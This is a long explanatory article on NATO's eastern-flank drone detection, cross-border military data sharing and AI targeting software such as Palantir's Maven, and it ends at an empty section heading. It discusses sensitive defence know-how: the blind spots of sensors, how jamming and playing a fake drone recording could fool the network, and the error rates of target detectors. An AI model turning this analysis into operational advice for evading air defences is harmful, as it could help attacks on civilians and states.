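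Latvia and Estonia have set themselves short deadlines. European Pravda's *Latvia aims to cover border with Russia with drone detection systems* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Latvia's defence minister ordered radars and other detection equipment to be in place along the entire eastern border by the end of September, although the country still had to buy some of it. Estonia switched on its first fixed drone sensors at three places in May and wants to cover about 294 kilometres by the end of the year. Euromaidan Press' *Estonia switches on first border sensors to detect drones* (2026) gives an estimate of €500 million for the full system, including electronic warfare equipment, or about €1.7 million per kilometre.

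Radio receivers can, without transmitting anything themselves, pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, the video the drone sends back, or the radios and radars of an army on the move. Their range depends mostly on the transmitter, so they can detect a powerful radar from much farther away than a small drone. Lithuania has been testing a version of Sky Fortress that detects both sound and radio signals and compares them with a library of known signatures, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania tests Ukrainian SkyFortress drone detection system* (2026).

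Sensors that detect radio signals cannot find a drone that isn't transmitting. A drone that follows a stored route may transmit nothing, and one steered through a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to intercept. An army gathering for an invasion would find it much harder to maintain radio silence for weeks.

### Drones and satellites

A tethered drone hovers over one spot and draws power through its cable, so it can stay up far longer than a drone on batteries. From a height of 100 metres, the horizon is about 36 kilometres away, although trees hide much of the ground in between. Strong wind or ice can force the drone down.

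Long-range drones can look behind the front, where an attacker would assemble reserves and artillery. Rosenberg wanted them to keep a "persistent stare" on enemy formations, and Sawser's list calls for models cheap enough to lose, with sensors that crews can swap. The slides mark drone sensors at about 65, 150 and 300 kilometres without defining those distances. The figures are more likely to show how deep different units want to watch than how far a camera can see, because no cheap drone could recognise a tank from 300 kilometres away. A drone watching that far into Russia would have to fly there, past air defences and jamming.

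Satellites can photograph areas deep inside Russia without entering its airspace, or map them with radar, which also works through cloud and at night. Most pass over a place only briefly, so they are more useful for detecting a new camp or a trainload of tanks than for following a vehicle. They generally can't detect a small drone in flight. Europe's reliance on American satellites is another weakness, and Rosenberg named space among the areas where NATO still depends heavily on the United States.

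### Tip and cue

Searching everywhere with the best sensors would be very expensive. The usual solution is "tip and cue", in which a cheap sensor covering a wide area detects something and a better one then examines it. For example, a microphone might pick up an engine, a radar would then search that part of the sky and find the aircraft, and a drone with a camera would fly over to identify it. Rosenberg used the phrase more broadly, to include directing weapons at what the sensors find.

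Latvia did something similar on 1 November 2026. After its forces noticed a drone near the eastern border, they sent up an interceptor drone, which gave them an initial identification. The intruder flew back into Russia 19 minutes after the public alert. The Latvians later studied the data, consulted Ukrainian experts and concluded that it was probably a Russian Geran, according to nra.lv's *NBS atklāj, kādu valstu droni "viesojās" Latvijā* (2026). Two nights later, interceptors filmed another drone that looked Ukrainian. The closer look was worthwhile, even though it didn't immediately establish whose drones these were.

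A mistaken sensor report can waste a lot of effort. On 19 May, Latvian sensors reported a possible threat shortly before 11 a.m., and the authorities told people in nine municipalities to go indoors. Allied jets found nothing over Latvia, although one of them shot down a drone over Estonia. The last alerts ended just after 2 p.m. According to the Latvian National Armed Forces' *Press Conference Provides Information on the Situation in Latvian Airspace* (2026), objects and environmental conditions have misled radars and other sensors before.

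The second sensor also has to be in the right place. On the night of 10–11 November, a drone entered Latvia from Lithuania, crossed the country from south to north and headed for Estonia, where the sensors lost it. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti* reports that Latvia's interceptor units were all near the eastern border. A line of sensors facing Russia is less useful against a drone that has already passed it or that arrives from another ally's territory.

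### How many drones it would take

Watching the whole border continuously could take hundreds of drones. Suppose that one drone can watch 20 kilometres. TechRadar gives the border's length as 3,500 kilometres, so 175 drones would have to be on watch at any moment. If each drone spends a third of its time on watch and the rest charging, under repair or travelling to and from its post, the total is 525. The 20 kilometres and the one-third are illustrative assumptions, not NATO figures.

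If forest or hills covered 40% of the border and halved the distance a drone can watch there, the open part would need 105 drones in the air and the rest would need 140. Keeping those 245 drones in the air would take a fleet of 735. A second line farther back would double the fleet to 1,470.

Losses matter even more. If each of the 735 drones makes one eight-hour flight a day, and accidents or jamming destroy a drone on 1% of flights, NATO would have to replace about 220 a month. At 10%, which might be optimistic in a war, it would have to replace about 2,200 a month, three times the original fleet. So the "thousands of drones" in the August headlines are plausible even without counting attack drones.

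The calculation is optimistic because a drone patrolling 20 kilometres doesn't see the whole stretch at once, and something fast could cross behind it. Extra drones also wouldn't help if an ice storm stopped them all from flying on the same night, which is a good reason to keep microphones and radars on the ground.

### What the sensors record about civilians

The sensors inevitably record people who live and work along the border. Polish guards can follow all movement in the border strip from their monitoring centre, including by farmers and hikers. Zvook's microphones record nearby sounds and pass on short clips, which could conceivably include a voice.

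Keeping people away from the border reduces the problem in some places. In March 2025 Poland kept a buffer zone along 78 kilometres of the border in place for another 90 days. Most of it was 200 metres wide, but one section reached nearly four kilometres. The zone also restricts residents and makes it harder for outsiders to see how the guards treat migrants. Critics of the Polish barrier have focused more on that treatment than on the recordings. In DW's *What will be the human cost of Poland's new border defenses?*, one critic argued that border security should not come at the expense of "the rights and dignity of people on the move".

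The privacy rules that apply depend largely on who runs the sensor and why. EU data protection law generally covers police and border guards when they handle personal data, but it does not cover national security activities, which would include most military surveillance. That boundary could become hard to maintain as agencies share more data. Lithuania is building a system to combine data from its armed forces, border guards and other agencies, and plans to connect it later to the platforms that NATO allies use to share data. Footage that a border guard collected to catch a smuggler could then end up in a military network, and the people it shows might have much less legal protection there.

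## How countries would share the data

The countries along NATO's eastern border bought their sensors and weapons separately, and much of this equipment runs on secret national networks that can't exchange data automatically. One exception is that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have combined data from their long-range air surveillance radars for more than two decades. But those radars often miss small drones flying low, and the microphones and short-range radars that might detect them generally send their data to a national or even a local system.

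A drone can therefore cross a border before the country on the other side is warned. Suppose Latvian microphones pick up a drone 15 kilometres from Lithuania, flying towards it at 180 kilometres an hour. The drone will reach the border in five minutes. If the Latvians spend two minutes checking the alert and another two getting the right Lithuanian officer on the telephone, the drone will be only 3 kilometres from the border when the Lithuanians start looking for it.

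Connecting the systems one by one would take a lot of work, because any two that use different formats need software to translate between them. If each of the eight countries in EFDI's first group had one system, linking every pair would take 28 translators, and linking all 32 allies this way would take 496. If everyone agrees on a common format, each system needs only one translator, so the totals fall to eight and 32. Countries have many systems each, which makes the reduction larger.

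The hard part is getting countries to agree on how to share data. Major Ben Johnston, a British planner at the US Army's air defence command in Europe, said in June that "Joint is hard, multinational is much harder", where "joint" means different services, such as an army and an air force, working together. According to *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Watkins, 2026), he was referring to differences in language and to technical standards that countries do not quite meet.

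### From Latvian microphones to Lithuanian screens

Gent gave Rozouvan a rough outline of how the data backbone would handle a drone that a microphone detects. The developers have to work out what happens to the raw data, how to process it, how to pass it to a neighbouring country and how quickly someone can respond. Gent didn't give technical details, so those in the following example are only plausible choices.

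Suppose a drone enters south-eastern Latvia from Belarus and turns towards Lithuania. Several microphones pick up the engine, and a small computer nearby works out what it is and roughly where it is. Processing the sound close to the microphones greatly reduces the amount of data that has to be sent. Uncompressed audio of modest quality needs about 256 kilobits per second, while a 200-byte report every second needs 1.6, which is 160 times less. A radio link too weak to carry the audio could still carry the reports.

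Software then converts the report to the common format, which gives the drone's position, speed and probable type, the time of detection, and an estimate of the possible error in each. The two countries' clocks need to agree closely, because if a Latvian clock is five seconds off, the drone appears 250 metres from where it really is. The countries also need to mean the same thing by words such as "unknown" and "hostile", since a Lithuanian crew might react very differently to each.

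Next, the Latvian system applies access rules. Latvia might let Lithuanian air defence see the drone's position, speed and type, but withhold the recording and the exact locations of its microphones. Latvia's cloud (the data centres that hold its military data) then sends the permitted part of the report to Lithuania's. Rosenberg told Manea that each country would keep a "sovereign cloud" of this kind.

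In Lithuania, software checks whether the country's own sensors have already found the same aircraft, so that one drone doesn't appear twice on the screen. An operator turns a radar or camera towards the place where the drone is expected to cross the border. The operator can prepare to respond, but permission to fire across the border must come from outside the network.

If all the links work, most of this should take seconds. A drone at this speed flies about 600 metres in the roughly 12 seconds a Zvook alert takes. A transfer between two countries' clouds would add some delay, but the officers developing the backbone haven't published a figure for it.

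### What a country controls once it has shared

American commanders emphasise that allies would not have to give up their data. On 3 December 2026, at LANDEURO, an army conference in Wiesbaden, Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, described "one kill web, nation to nation" in which "every nation keeps ownership and control of its own data". *US Army Working To Establish Data-Sharing ‘Kill Web’ Across NATO’s Eastern Flank* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the fullest account of the speech. It was published by Antiwar.com, which opposes American military interventions. *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank* (Adamowski, 2026) reported the same remark.

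In May, Gent told Rozouvan that the backbone was still "in design and development", and that programmers from several countries had been working on it with companies and NATO for three months. Norrie later said that the web "lets" sensors, weapons and command posts pass data, as if it were already working, but was probably describing the finished design.

He also called the network "identity-based". Such a network checks each person or machine that requests data and releases only what that person or machine is allowed to see. On older military networks, anyone who can log in can often see most of the data. A Lithuanian radar operator could get the drone's position without being able to search Latvia's archive, and Latvia could withdraw the permission the next day.

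If Latvia withdrew Lithuania's access to its data, Lithuania would receive no new reports but would still know what the old ones contained. Once a position has appeared on a Lithuanian screen, Latvia has to trust Lithuania to handle it properly, as it would if an officer had read it out over the telephone. Technical controls such as encryption with expiring keys can make copies harder to reuse, but they don't remove the need for trust.

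Shared reports can also reveal information a country wants to keep secret. If the tracks Latvia shares regularly begin at the same few places, an analyst could work out where its sensors are and, more seriously, where it has none. Latvia could reduce this risk by delaying its reports or making the positions less precise, but the reports would then be less useful for stopping a drone.

In *US Army officials want unique ‘data backbone’ to power NATO eastern defense*, Adamowski (2026) reported commanders saying that allies could share data freely while keeping control of their operations. So a country could, in principle, pass on everything its radars detect and still decide for itself when its weapons fire.

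### Standards that exist and standards still to be written

NATO already has standards for much of this. Allied aircraft, ships and air defence units have used Link 16, a jam-resistant radio network with fixed message formats, for decades. It works well for fighter jets and Patriot batteries, but it is poorly suited to connecting thousands of microphones because the terminals are expensive and governments control access to the encryption. Many European radars send data in ASTERIX, a format from civilian air traffic control. For counter-drone equipment, British government scientists developed SAPIENT, a standard that lets sensors from different manufacturers send data to the same software, and NATO has tried it in its counter-drone exercises. NATO also has standards for labelling data by secrecy level, which the access rules in the Latvian example would need.

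Norrie promised "a common data layer with open standards", but the published parts of the speech do not name the standards. Any manufacturer can read and build to an open standard, so a country can buy a radar from one company and software from another. Johnston made the same demand of industry in stronger terms, telling companies at the Eurosatory arms fair that "the days of proprietary firewalls can no longer be sustained", according to Watkins.

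Two manufacturers can follow the same written standard and still produce systems that can't interpret each other's data, so NATO tests for this every year in an event called Steadfast Cobalt. In April 2026, about 700 people from 34 NATO bodies in 14 countries spent more than three weeks on its first phase, according to the alliance's communications agency, NCIA (2026). They were checking systems that NATO already runs or can deploy. EFDI would add a much more varied collection of cheap sensors, and Rosenberg wants many of them to get new software every few weeks.

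### When the cloud is out of reach

Russia would try to cut the links between the border and the data centres early in a war, so the backbone can't depend on them. Norrie described a network that would rely on the cloud "to find itself" and on the "tactical edge" to keep running. The tactical edge means the computers troops have with them, in a vehicle or a command post. He seems to have meant that units would use the cloud to find out which sensors and weapons are on the network and to get permissions, and that local computers would then do the work. He also called the network "self-healing", which normally means that it reroutes data when a link fails.

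In the Latvian example, if the cloud became unavailable, the computer by the microphones would still identify the drone, and a nearby command post could still combine its report with those of local radars. That command post could also warn a Lithuanian one if engineers had set up a direct link across the border in advance. Otherwise, the officers would have to go back to warning each other by telephone.

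A command post that has lost its link to the network can't see a drone coming from 100 kilometres away until a sensor it is still connected to picks it up. It also can't check whether somebody has withdrawn a permission since the link failed. If the enemy captured a laptop with valid credentials, the post might go on accepting it. The designers could make permissions expire after a few hours, but a unit that stayed cut off for longer would lose access to data it needed. When the link returns, the software has to merge several versions of what happened, some of them contradictory.

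### Digital Shield, November 2025

The clearest public example of such a network in use is Digital Shield 1.0, an exercise in Tallinn in early November 2025. The US Army's 10th Army Air and Missile Defense Command, the Estonian Defence Forces and engineers from Anduril, an American defence company, took part. ASDNews published an account of the exercise. Unmanned Airspace's *Anduril demonstrates C-UAS/air defence digital data shield for NATO’s Eastern flank* carried most of the same text and attributed it to an Anduril press release, so the results are best read as the company's description of its own product.

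Over five days, the engineers connected two Estonian radars: a Giraffe AMB, which watches the air at short and medium range, and an AN/TPQ-50, which tracks rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. They added the Sky Fortress microphones and Dowding, a feed of drone detections from commercial and military sensors that the US Army in Europe already used. Anduril's Lattice software combined the four sources. Operators at the radar sites, the Estonian air surveillance centre and an American data team could see the same tracks at the same time and use them to tell drones from birds.

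The account gives measurements only of how long the work took. Anduril had its portable computing and communications kits running within 48 hours, and the company says it finished in days what traditionally takes months of integration and certification. That speed would be useful, if the claim is true, because EFDI involves many systems. But connecting equipment for an exercise is easier than getting permission to leave it connected to a secret network, and it is unclear from the account whether the Estonians kept the connection afterwards.

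Anduril gives no figures for the delay between detection and display, the accuracy of the combined tracks or the number of birds that operators mistook for drones. It says the network kept data moving when connections were "jammed, weak, or cut off", but does not describe the jamming. Anduril's example of an Estonian radar sharing data with Latvian air defence batteries was the eventual goal. Digital Shield connected American and Estonian forces, which is a smaller step than connecting two neighbours that each own their sensors, weapons and cloud.

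Johnston later said the purpose of Digital Shield was "moving data faster from various sensors into the right effector" and that it should bring commercial counter-drone systems into a single picture of the air. The cross-border test that Gent described to Rozouvan would be more informative because it is supposed to send targeting data over the backbone itself.

### The European projects

The European Union is funding a similar network through LATACC (Land Tactical Collaborative Combat), a project led by the French defence company Thales. In early November 2026, forces from France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Norway, Greece, Estonia and Sweden tested it in France. Libertad Digital's *El proyecto LATACC inicia su segunda fase para impulsar el combate terrestre* (2026) reports that the systems combined radar and camera data to detect, classify and track drones and ground vehicles, and that troops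 from one country could act on what another country's troops had found. The project has now begun its second phase.

LATACC began with a €49 million grant, according to Thales, although Libertad Digital puts the EU's contribution at €45 million. It brings together 36 companies and research institutes from 13 countries, including Rheinmetall, Leonardo, Indra and Saab. The November test focused on platoons and companies, units of very roughly 30 to 200 soldiers. EFDI is supposed to work on a larger scale, connecting whole countries and weapons that reach far behind the front.

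The two efforts could work well together. A platoon could use LATACC's software to find a vehicle, and the EFDI backbone could pass that target to a rocket launcher in the next country. But American planners have concentrated their work on the backbone in the Baltic states and Poland, and of those four countries, only Estonia is among the eight in the test. Without coordination, Estonia could end up with two systems for sharing targets while Latvia and Lithuania have only one.

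Thales also leads EISNET, an EU project for air and missile defence with 23 partners from 12 member states, according to Thales. EISNET is meant to lead towards an open standard for all suppliers of air defence systems, according to a description published by Unmanned Airspace. That aim is close to Norrie's "common data layer", so the two could become one standard or rivals. Analisi Difesa's *Il consorzio europeo guidato da Indra presenta un sistema all’avanguardia* (2026) reports that another European consortium, led by the Spanish company Indra and including Leonardo and Atos, presented its own military command system in December.

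Ruitenberg (2026), in *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test*, describes LATACC as one of several European efforts to share tactical data, alongside EFDI. Engineers can link these efforts with a gateway, a program that translates between two networks, so they don't have to compete technically. But each gateway adds delay and can lose details such as the estimated error in a position. Commercial competition is harder to avoid, because whichever company supplies the central software will have an advantage when countries buy the equipment that connects to it.

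### Poland's air defence network

Poland already has its own kill web for air defence, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which Northrop Grumman developed for the US Army. A traditional Patriot battery relies on its own radar, so its launchers are of little use if that radar is destroyed or a hill blocks its view. IBCS lets a launcher fire using data from another radar on the network. Poland, the first foreign buyer, bought IBCS for its Patriot batteries and plans to connect its shorter-range missiles as well.

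This requires much better data than the Latvian drone warning. An interceptor needs a position accurate to within metres and updated many times during its flight, while the microphones might be wrong by several hundred metres. A report from Latvia could still direct a Polish radar to the right area. IBCS is therefore best seen as one of the national systems that the EFDI backbone would connect, not as an alternative to it.

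IBCS would be a poor model for the whole border, because it is expensive and most countries in the region use other air defence networks. But it shows that separating sensors from weapons is technically possible. Doing the same between countries is harder, because Poland would have to decide how much of its most sensitive air defence data to share with its neighbours, and American export rules could limit what it can pass on.

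### Jamming, hacking and false reports

Radio links are the easiest part of the network to attack, because a strong enough transmitter can drown them out. Directional antennas and frequent changes of frequency help. Fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but saboteurs or artillery can cut it. Russia can also disrupt the network by jamming the satellite navigation signals that many sensors use to set their clocks, and countries around the Baltic have complained about such jamming for years. Sensors with inaccurate clocks would place the same drone in different locations, and the software might then display it as several drones.

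Hackers could do more damage than jammers because the countries would be connected. An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The same attack cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. Separate national clouds and identity checks should make it harder for an intruder in one country to reach the others. They would help less if the intruder got into software that every country had installed, such as the translator for the common format.

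False data may be the most difficult problem, since it can come from a sensor that is working properly. If someone played a recording of a Shahed drone near a microphone, for example, the false report would come from the right device with valid credentials. The usual defence is to wait for a different type of sensor to confirm the report, but this takes time, and sometimes no other sensor is in range. On a shared network, a mistake like Latvia's false alarm of 19 May could cause alerts in several countries.

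Sharing can make a weak report look strong. Suppose the odds that a drone is in a particular area are 1 to 100, and a Latvian microphone is ten times as likely to send an alert if there is a drone as if there isn't. After an alert, the odds are 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance. If the same alert then reaches Lithuania by a second route and the software counts it as independent, the odds rise to 1 to 1, a 50% chance, although there is no new evidence. To prevent this, each report has to identify the sensor it came from, though Latvia could use a code number instead of the microphone's location.

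### Dependence on the United States

Much of the technology around the backbone is American. Anduril supplied the software for Digital Shield, Northrop Grumman makes IBCS, and Palantir's Maven Smart System would present the combined data to commanders. The headquarters leading the work is also American. This gives the United States influence over the system even if every country keeps its own data, because the software needs updates, licences and people who know how to repair it.

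European governments have reason to worry about relying on US intelligence. In March 2025, the Trump administration stopped sharing it with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on the Ukrainian government. A similar decision during a crisis in the Baltics could leave allies with a working network but much less intelligence to share on it. Storing data in Europe wouldn't fully protect it from US access either, because US law could require an American company running a country's cloud to hand over data it controls.

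Thales is trying to sell an alternative. In September 2026 it launched HexaForce, a command platform intended to help allied forces work together, according to *Thales launches HexaForce AI command platform for Nato, allies* (Singsit, 2026). A week later the company was "quite advanced" in talks with several NATO countries about its AI-powered command software, according to *Thales in ‘quite advanced’ talks with NATO countries on AI-powered command software* (Ruitenberg, 2026). Thales says about 30 NATO command centres already have its software for displaying a shared picture of operations.

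Open standards would make it easier for a country to replace an American program with a European one and still share data with its neighbours. They would do little to reduce NATO's other dependencies on the United States. When Manea asked how far the alliance relies on the Americans, Rosenberg's list also included intelligence, surveillance across the whole theatre, long-range weapons, and air and missile defence. Europeans could write all the software themselves and still need American satellites to find a Russian missile brigade far behind the border.

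## What the AI does with the data

Once the sensors' reports are on the network, software has to turn them into information an officer can use. This involves several tasks that go wrong in different ways, though press reports call them all "AI".

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | An image or a sound recording | A box around a possible vehicle, or an alert for a possible engine | Missing a tank under branches, or flagging a tractor |
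| Matching reports | Reports from several sensors | One entry for each object | Counting one drone twice, or merging two into one |
| Tracking | Positions of an object over time | Its path, speed and likely next position | Losing a truck in a forest and following another one out |
| Classifying | The image, sound or radar echo of an object | A label, such as "T-72 tank", with a confidence score | Taking a howitzer for a tank |
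| Ranking threats | Labelled objects and the positions of NATO's own forces | A list with the most urgent threat on top | Putting a decoy above a real missile launcher |
| Suggesting a response | A target and the effectors available | One or more ways to strike it | Proposing a plan that nobody can carry out |

The detection software gives each possible object a score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. With a lower threshold, the software finds more hidden tanks but also flags more tractors by mistake.

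Matching has a similar trade-off, because two sensors rarely put a drone in exactly the same place. Software that allows too little for this difference shows one drone as two, while software that allows too much shows two drones flying close together as one. Tracking software predicts where an object will be next and looks for a new report near that spot, but the prediction soon becomes useless without new reports. Ten minutes after driving into a forest at 40 kilometres an hour, a column could have parked or could be almost 7 kilometres farther on.

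Even a correct label doesn't show whose vehicle it is or what the crew intends. Some NATO armies also have T-72s, and a Ukrainian drone that strays over Latvia is not an attack. Ranking targets depends even more on human judgement, because someone has to decide in advance how much a missile launcher matters compared with a column of tanks.

Mistakes also carry over from one task to the next. If each of the first four tasks went right 95% of the time and the errors were unrelated, only about 81% of objects would reach the ranking without a mistake.

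### NATO's version of Maven

The program most often linked to these tasks is the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the American think tank CSIS.

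NATO finished buying its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that NATO did not disclose the price. The software is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. Staff first used it in an exercise in May 2025. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, expected the first real test to come in a larger exercise later that year, according to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2025).

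Janes (2026) reported that the joint command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the system by March 2026 and that the one at Norfolk in Virginia was due to get it that spring. On 22 June the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, and NATO's security board has cleared it for its classified network. David said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the system has more than 10,000 users.

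Public descriptions of what NATO's commanders see are brief. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, described a map of the threats to NATO and the positions of its own forces, according to Harici's *NATO deploys Palantir AI software to track Russian troop movements*, a Turkish summary of a report in The Times. Much more is public about the American version, which, according to CSIS, marks possible targets with yellow boxes on live video from drones or satellites. A user can select a target, compare nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. NATO's version may not have all of these functions.

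Palantir's software can also shorten the last step. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan (2026) reports that company representatives described a case in which the software sent a target straight to an aircraft's fire control computer, so the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. The representatives said the armed forces that use the software decide how much of this to automate.

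NATO's version has a safeguard for countries that share images on condition that nobody uses them for targeting. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that a tag in the image file can keep the image out of the targeting tools.

Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, are part of the system. NCIA listed them when it announced the purchase. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) carries a later statement from SHAPE, which names models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta among those the platform supports. How NATO uses them is less clear. The statement quotes Major General Ruprecht von Butler, the centre's commander, as saying that Maven automated "scripting and opposition forces responses" in a 2026 exercise. These tasks, writing the exercise's events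 and playing the enemy, are very different from choosing targets.

In the American version, analysts can ask a language model questions in ordinary language, and the model can look for patterns in thousands of detections. A language model can misread a report and still write a convincing summary of it, so an officer needs to be able to check the image or radar track behind the answer.

### What ties Maven to EFDI

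NATO has confirmed that Maven supports "intelligence fusion and targeting", but neither its announcement of the purchase nor its statement about full capability mentions EFDI. The more specific claims come mainly from documents that BILD obtained. According to The Next Web, Maven would be EFDI's "AI brain". If a drone spotted a Russian armoured column, the system would check the sighting against satellite images, radar and ground sensors. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian outlet, reported from the same documents that AI would also help assess what the Russian command might do next. That would be much harder than anything in the table, because there are few past invasions to learn from and Russia would try to mislead the software.

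Other evidence connects Maven to the plan. AllMind AI's *Army Europe chief unveils NATO eastern flank defense plan*, a short summary for investors, includes the purchase of Maven in what Donahue announced in 2025, a year before the leak. In 2026 David told a conference in Brussels that his team was working "to connect a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). The text posted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance lists an AI-enabled command network among EFDI's top priorities but doesn't name a product. Maven will probably have a large role, but nothing NATO has published commits every country on the border to using it.

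Poland's defence ministry signed its own five-year deal for Maven in late November 2026, worth roughly $300 million, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026). Jones (2026) reported in *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* that the Polish version will be called Saturn. Its purpose is to support military decision-making, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. The planners are building part of the data backbone in Poland, so the deal makes Maven harder to avoid.

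### How well software recognises targets

The best-known figures about Maven measure speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using it needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to CSIS. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran in 2026. Neither figure measures how often the software misidentified what it found.

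Open research gives a better idea of the errors. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well it finds each vehicle, labels it and draws a box around it. The score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't the percentage of vehicles found. The detector scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage sheets. Branches lowered the score most, to 54.1.

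The researchers then used an image generator to paint camouflage onto the training photographs. When these edited pictures made up a quarter of the training set, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9. Even drawing black bars across the training photographs raised it to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from teaching the detector to cope with partly hidden vehicles. This is encouraging for armies that have few pictures of camouflaged Russian equipment. But the photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to see and the hard part was identifying its type, whereas a drone high above a forest has to find the vehicle first.

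*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors for a European Defence Fund project. The test used 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, filmed in snow in Norway and in milder, partly rainy weather in France. The software only had to distinguish people from vehicles. The best detector scored 29.3 on a lenient measure that accepts a loosely placed box around an object. On a stricter measure, no detector scored above 10 for objects seen from the air that were less than about 32 pixels across.

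These scores are a poor guide to what a military system could do, because the detectors were trained on civilian pictures. Some also lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter to an artillery crew. The test does show that NATO can't just download a good detector and use it at the border. The effect of the snow can't be measured, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway.

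Fog can make AI detectors miss drones in camera images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes a test of one detector on ordinary camera images with artificial fog added. The detector's score fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, with most of the loss at low to moderate levels. It mostly missed the drones altogether. Training on foggy images helped at every level, but the detector still performed poorly in the thickest fog. Real fog may affect cameras differently.

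None of these three tests included decoys, a serious gap in the evidence because both sides in Ukraine use them. Russia sends cheap decoy drones such as the Gerbera along with its attack drones, and some carry reflectors that make them look bigger on radar. A good decoy poses a different problem for a detector than camouflage does, because the decoy is in plain view and looks like the target.

### How good the suggested plans are

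The US Air Force has tested software that suggests responses. In an experiment called DASH-2, staff and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with assigned aircraft and weapons. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but not all of their plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude said people would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future", Breaking Defense (2025) reported. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their three.

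The software did much better in the next experiment, DASH-3, in September 2025. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool produced plans in under a minute and 97% of them were workable, while people took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were workable. The comparison may overstate the software's advantage, because 97% is the best of several tools' results. The scenario also involved several services at once, which Air Force training doesn't usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Still, the alternative to imperfect software is often slow and imperfect planning by people. Both experiments began with known targets, so they don't show what happens when the software plans a strike on a wrongly identified target, such as a tractor.

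### Why most alerts could be false

Even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than NATO figures, that sensors along the border detect 10,000 objects a day, of which 10 are hostile and the rest are things like tractors, birds and light aircraft. A classifier catches 99% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of research on radar images, defines the false alarm rate as this second percentage, the share of harmless objects that are wrongly flagged. The classifier would raise about 100 false alarms a day and about 10 correct ones.

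- Real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) = about 9%

Officers would get an alert about every 13 minutes, and ten out of eleven would be false. If a second sensor of equal quality checked everything the first one flagged, and an alert went out only when both agreed, about 91% of alerts would be real. The second sensor would confirm 99% of the real alerts, leaving 9.8 a day, and 1% of the false ones, leaving 1.0 a day. But the system would miss a hostile object about every five days instead of every ten.

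This improvement depends on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes. Suppose 50 of the harmless objects are decoys that fool both sensors. The officers then receive 9.8 real alerts, 50 from decoys and one other false alarm, so only about 16% of the alerts are real. A third sensor would not help if the decoys could fool that one too.

Fog can cause two cameras watching the same place to make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the second camera repeats every mistake the first one makes, confirms all 100 false alerts, and the share of real alerts drops back to about 9%. The fog test suggests that missed targets would be the bigger problem. If fog cut each camera's catch rate from 99% to 40%, a system that required both to agree would detect at most four of the ten hostile objects, and fewer than two if the cameras' misses were unrelated. A radar and a camera are a better pair than two cameras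 because the same weather is unlikely to defeat both.

False alarms would matter less once a war had started. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were hostile, the first classifier alone would give 990 real alerts and 90 false ones, so about 92% of its alerts would be real. But EFDI is supposed to catch the first incursion, when hostile objects are still rare and a mistake could do the most political damage.

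### Depending on Palantir

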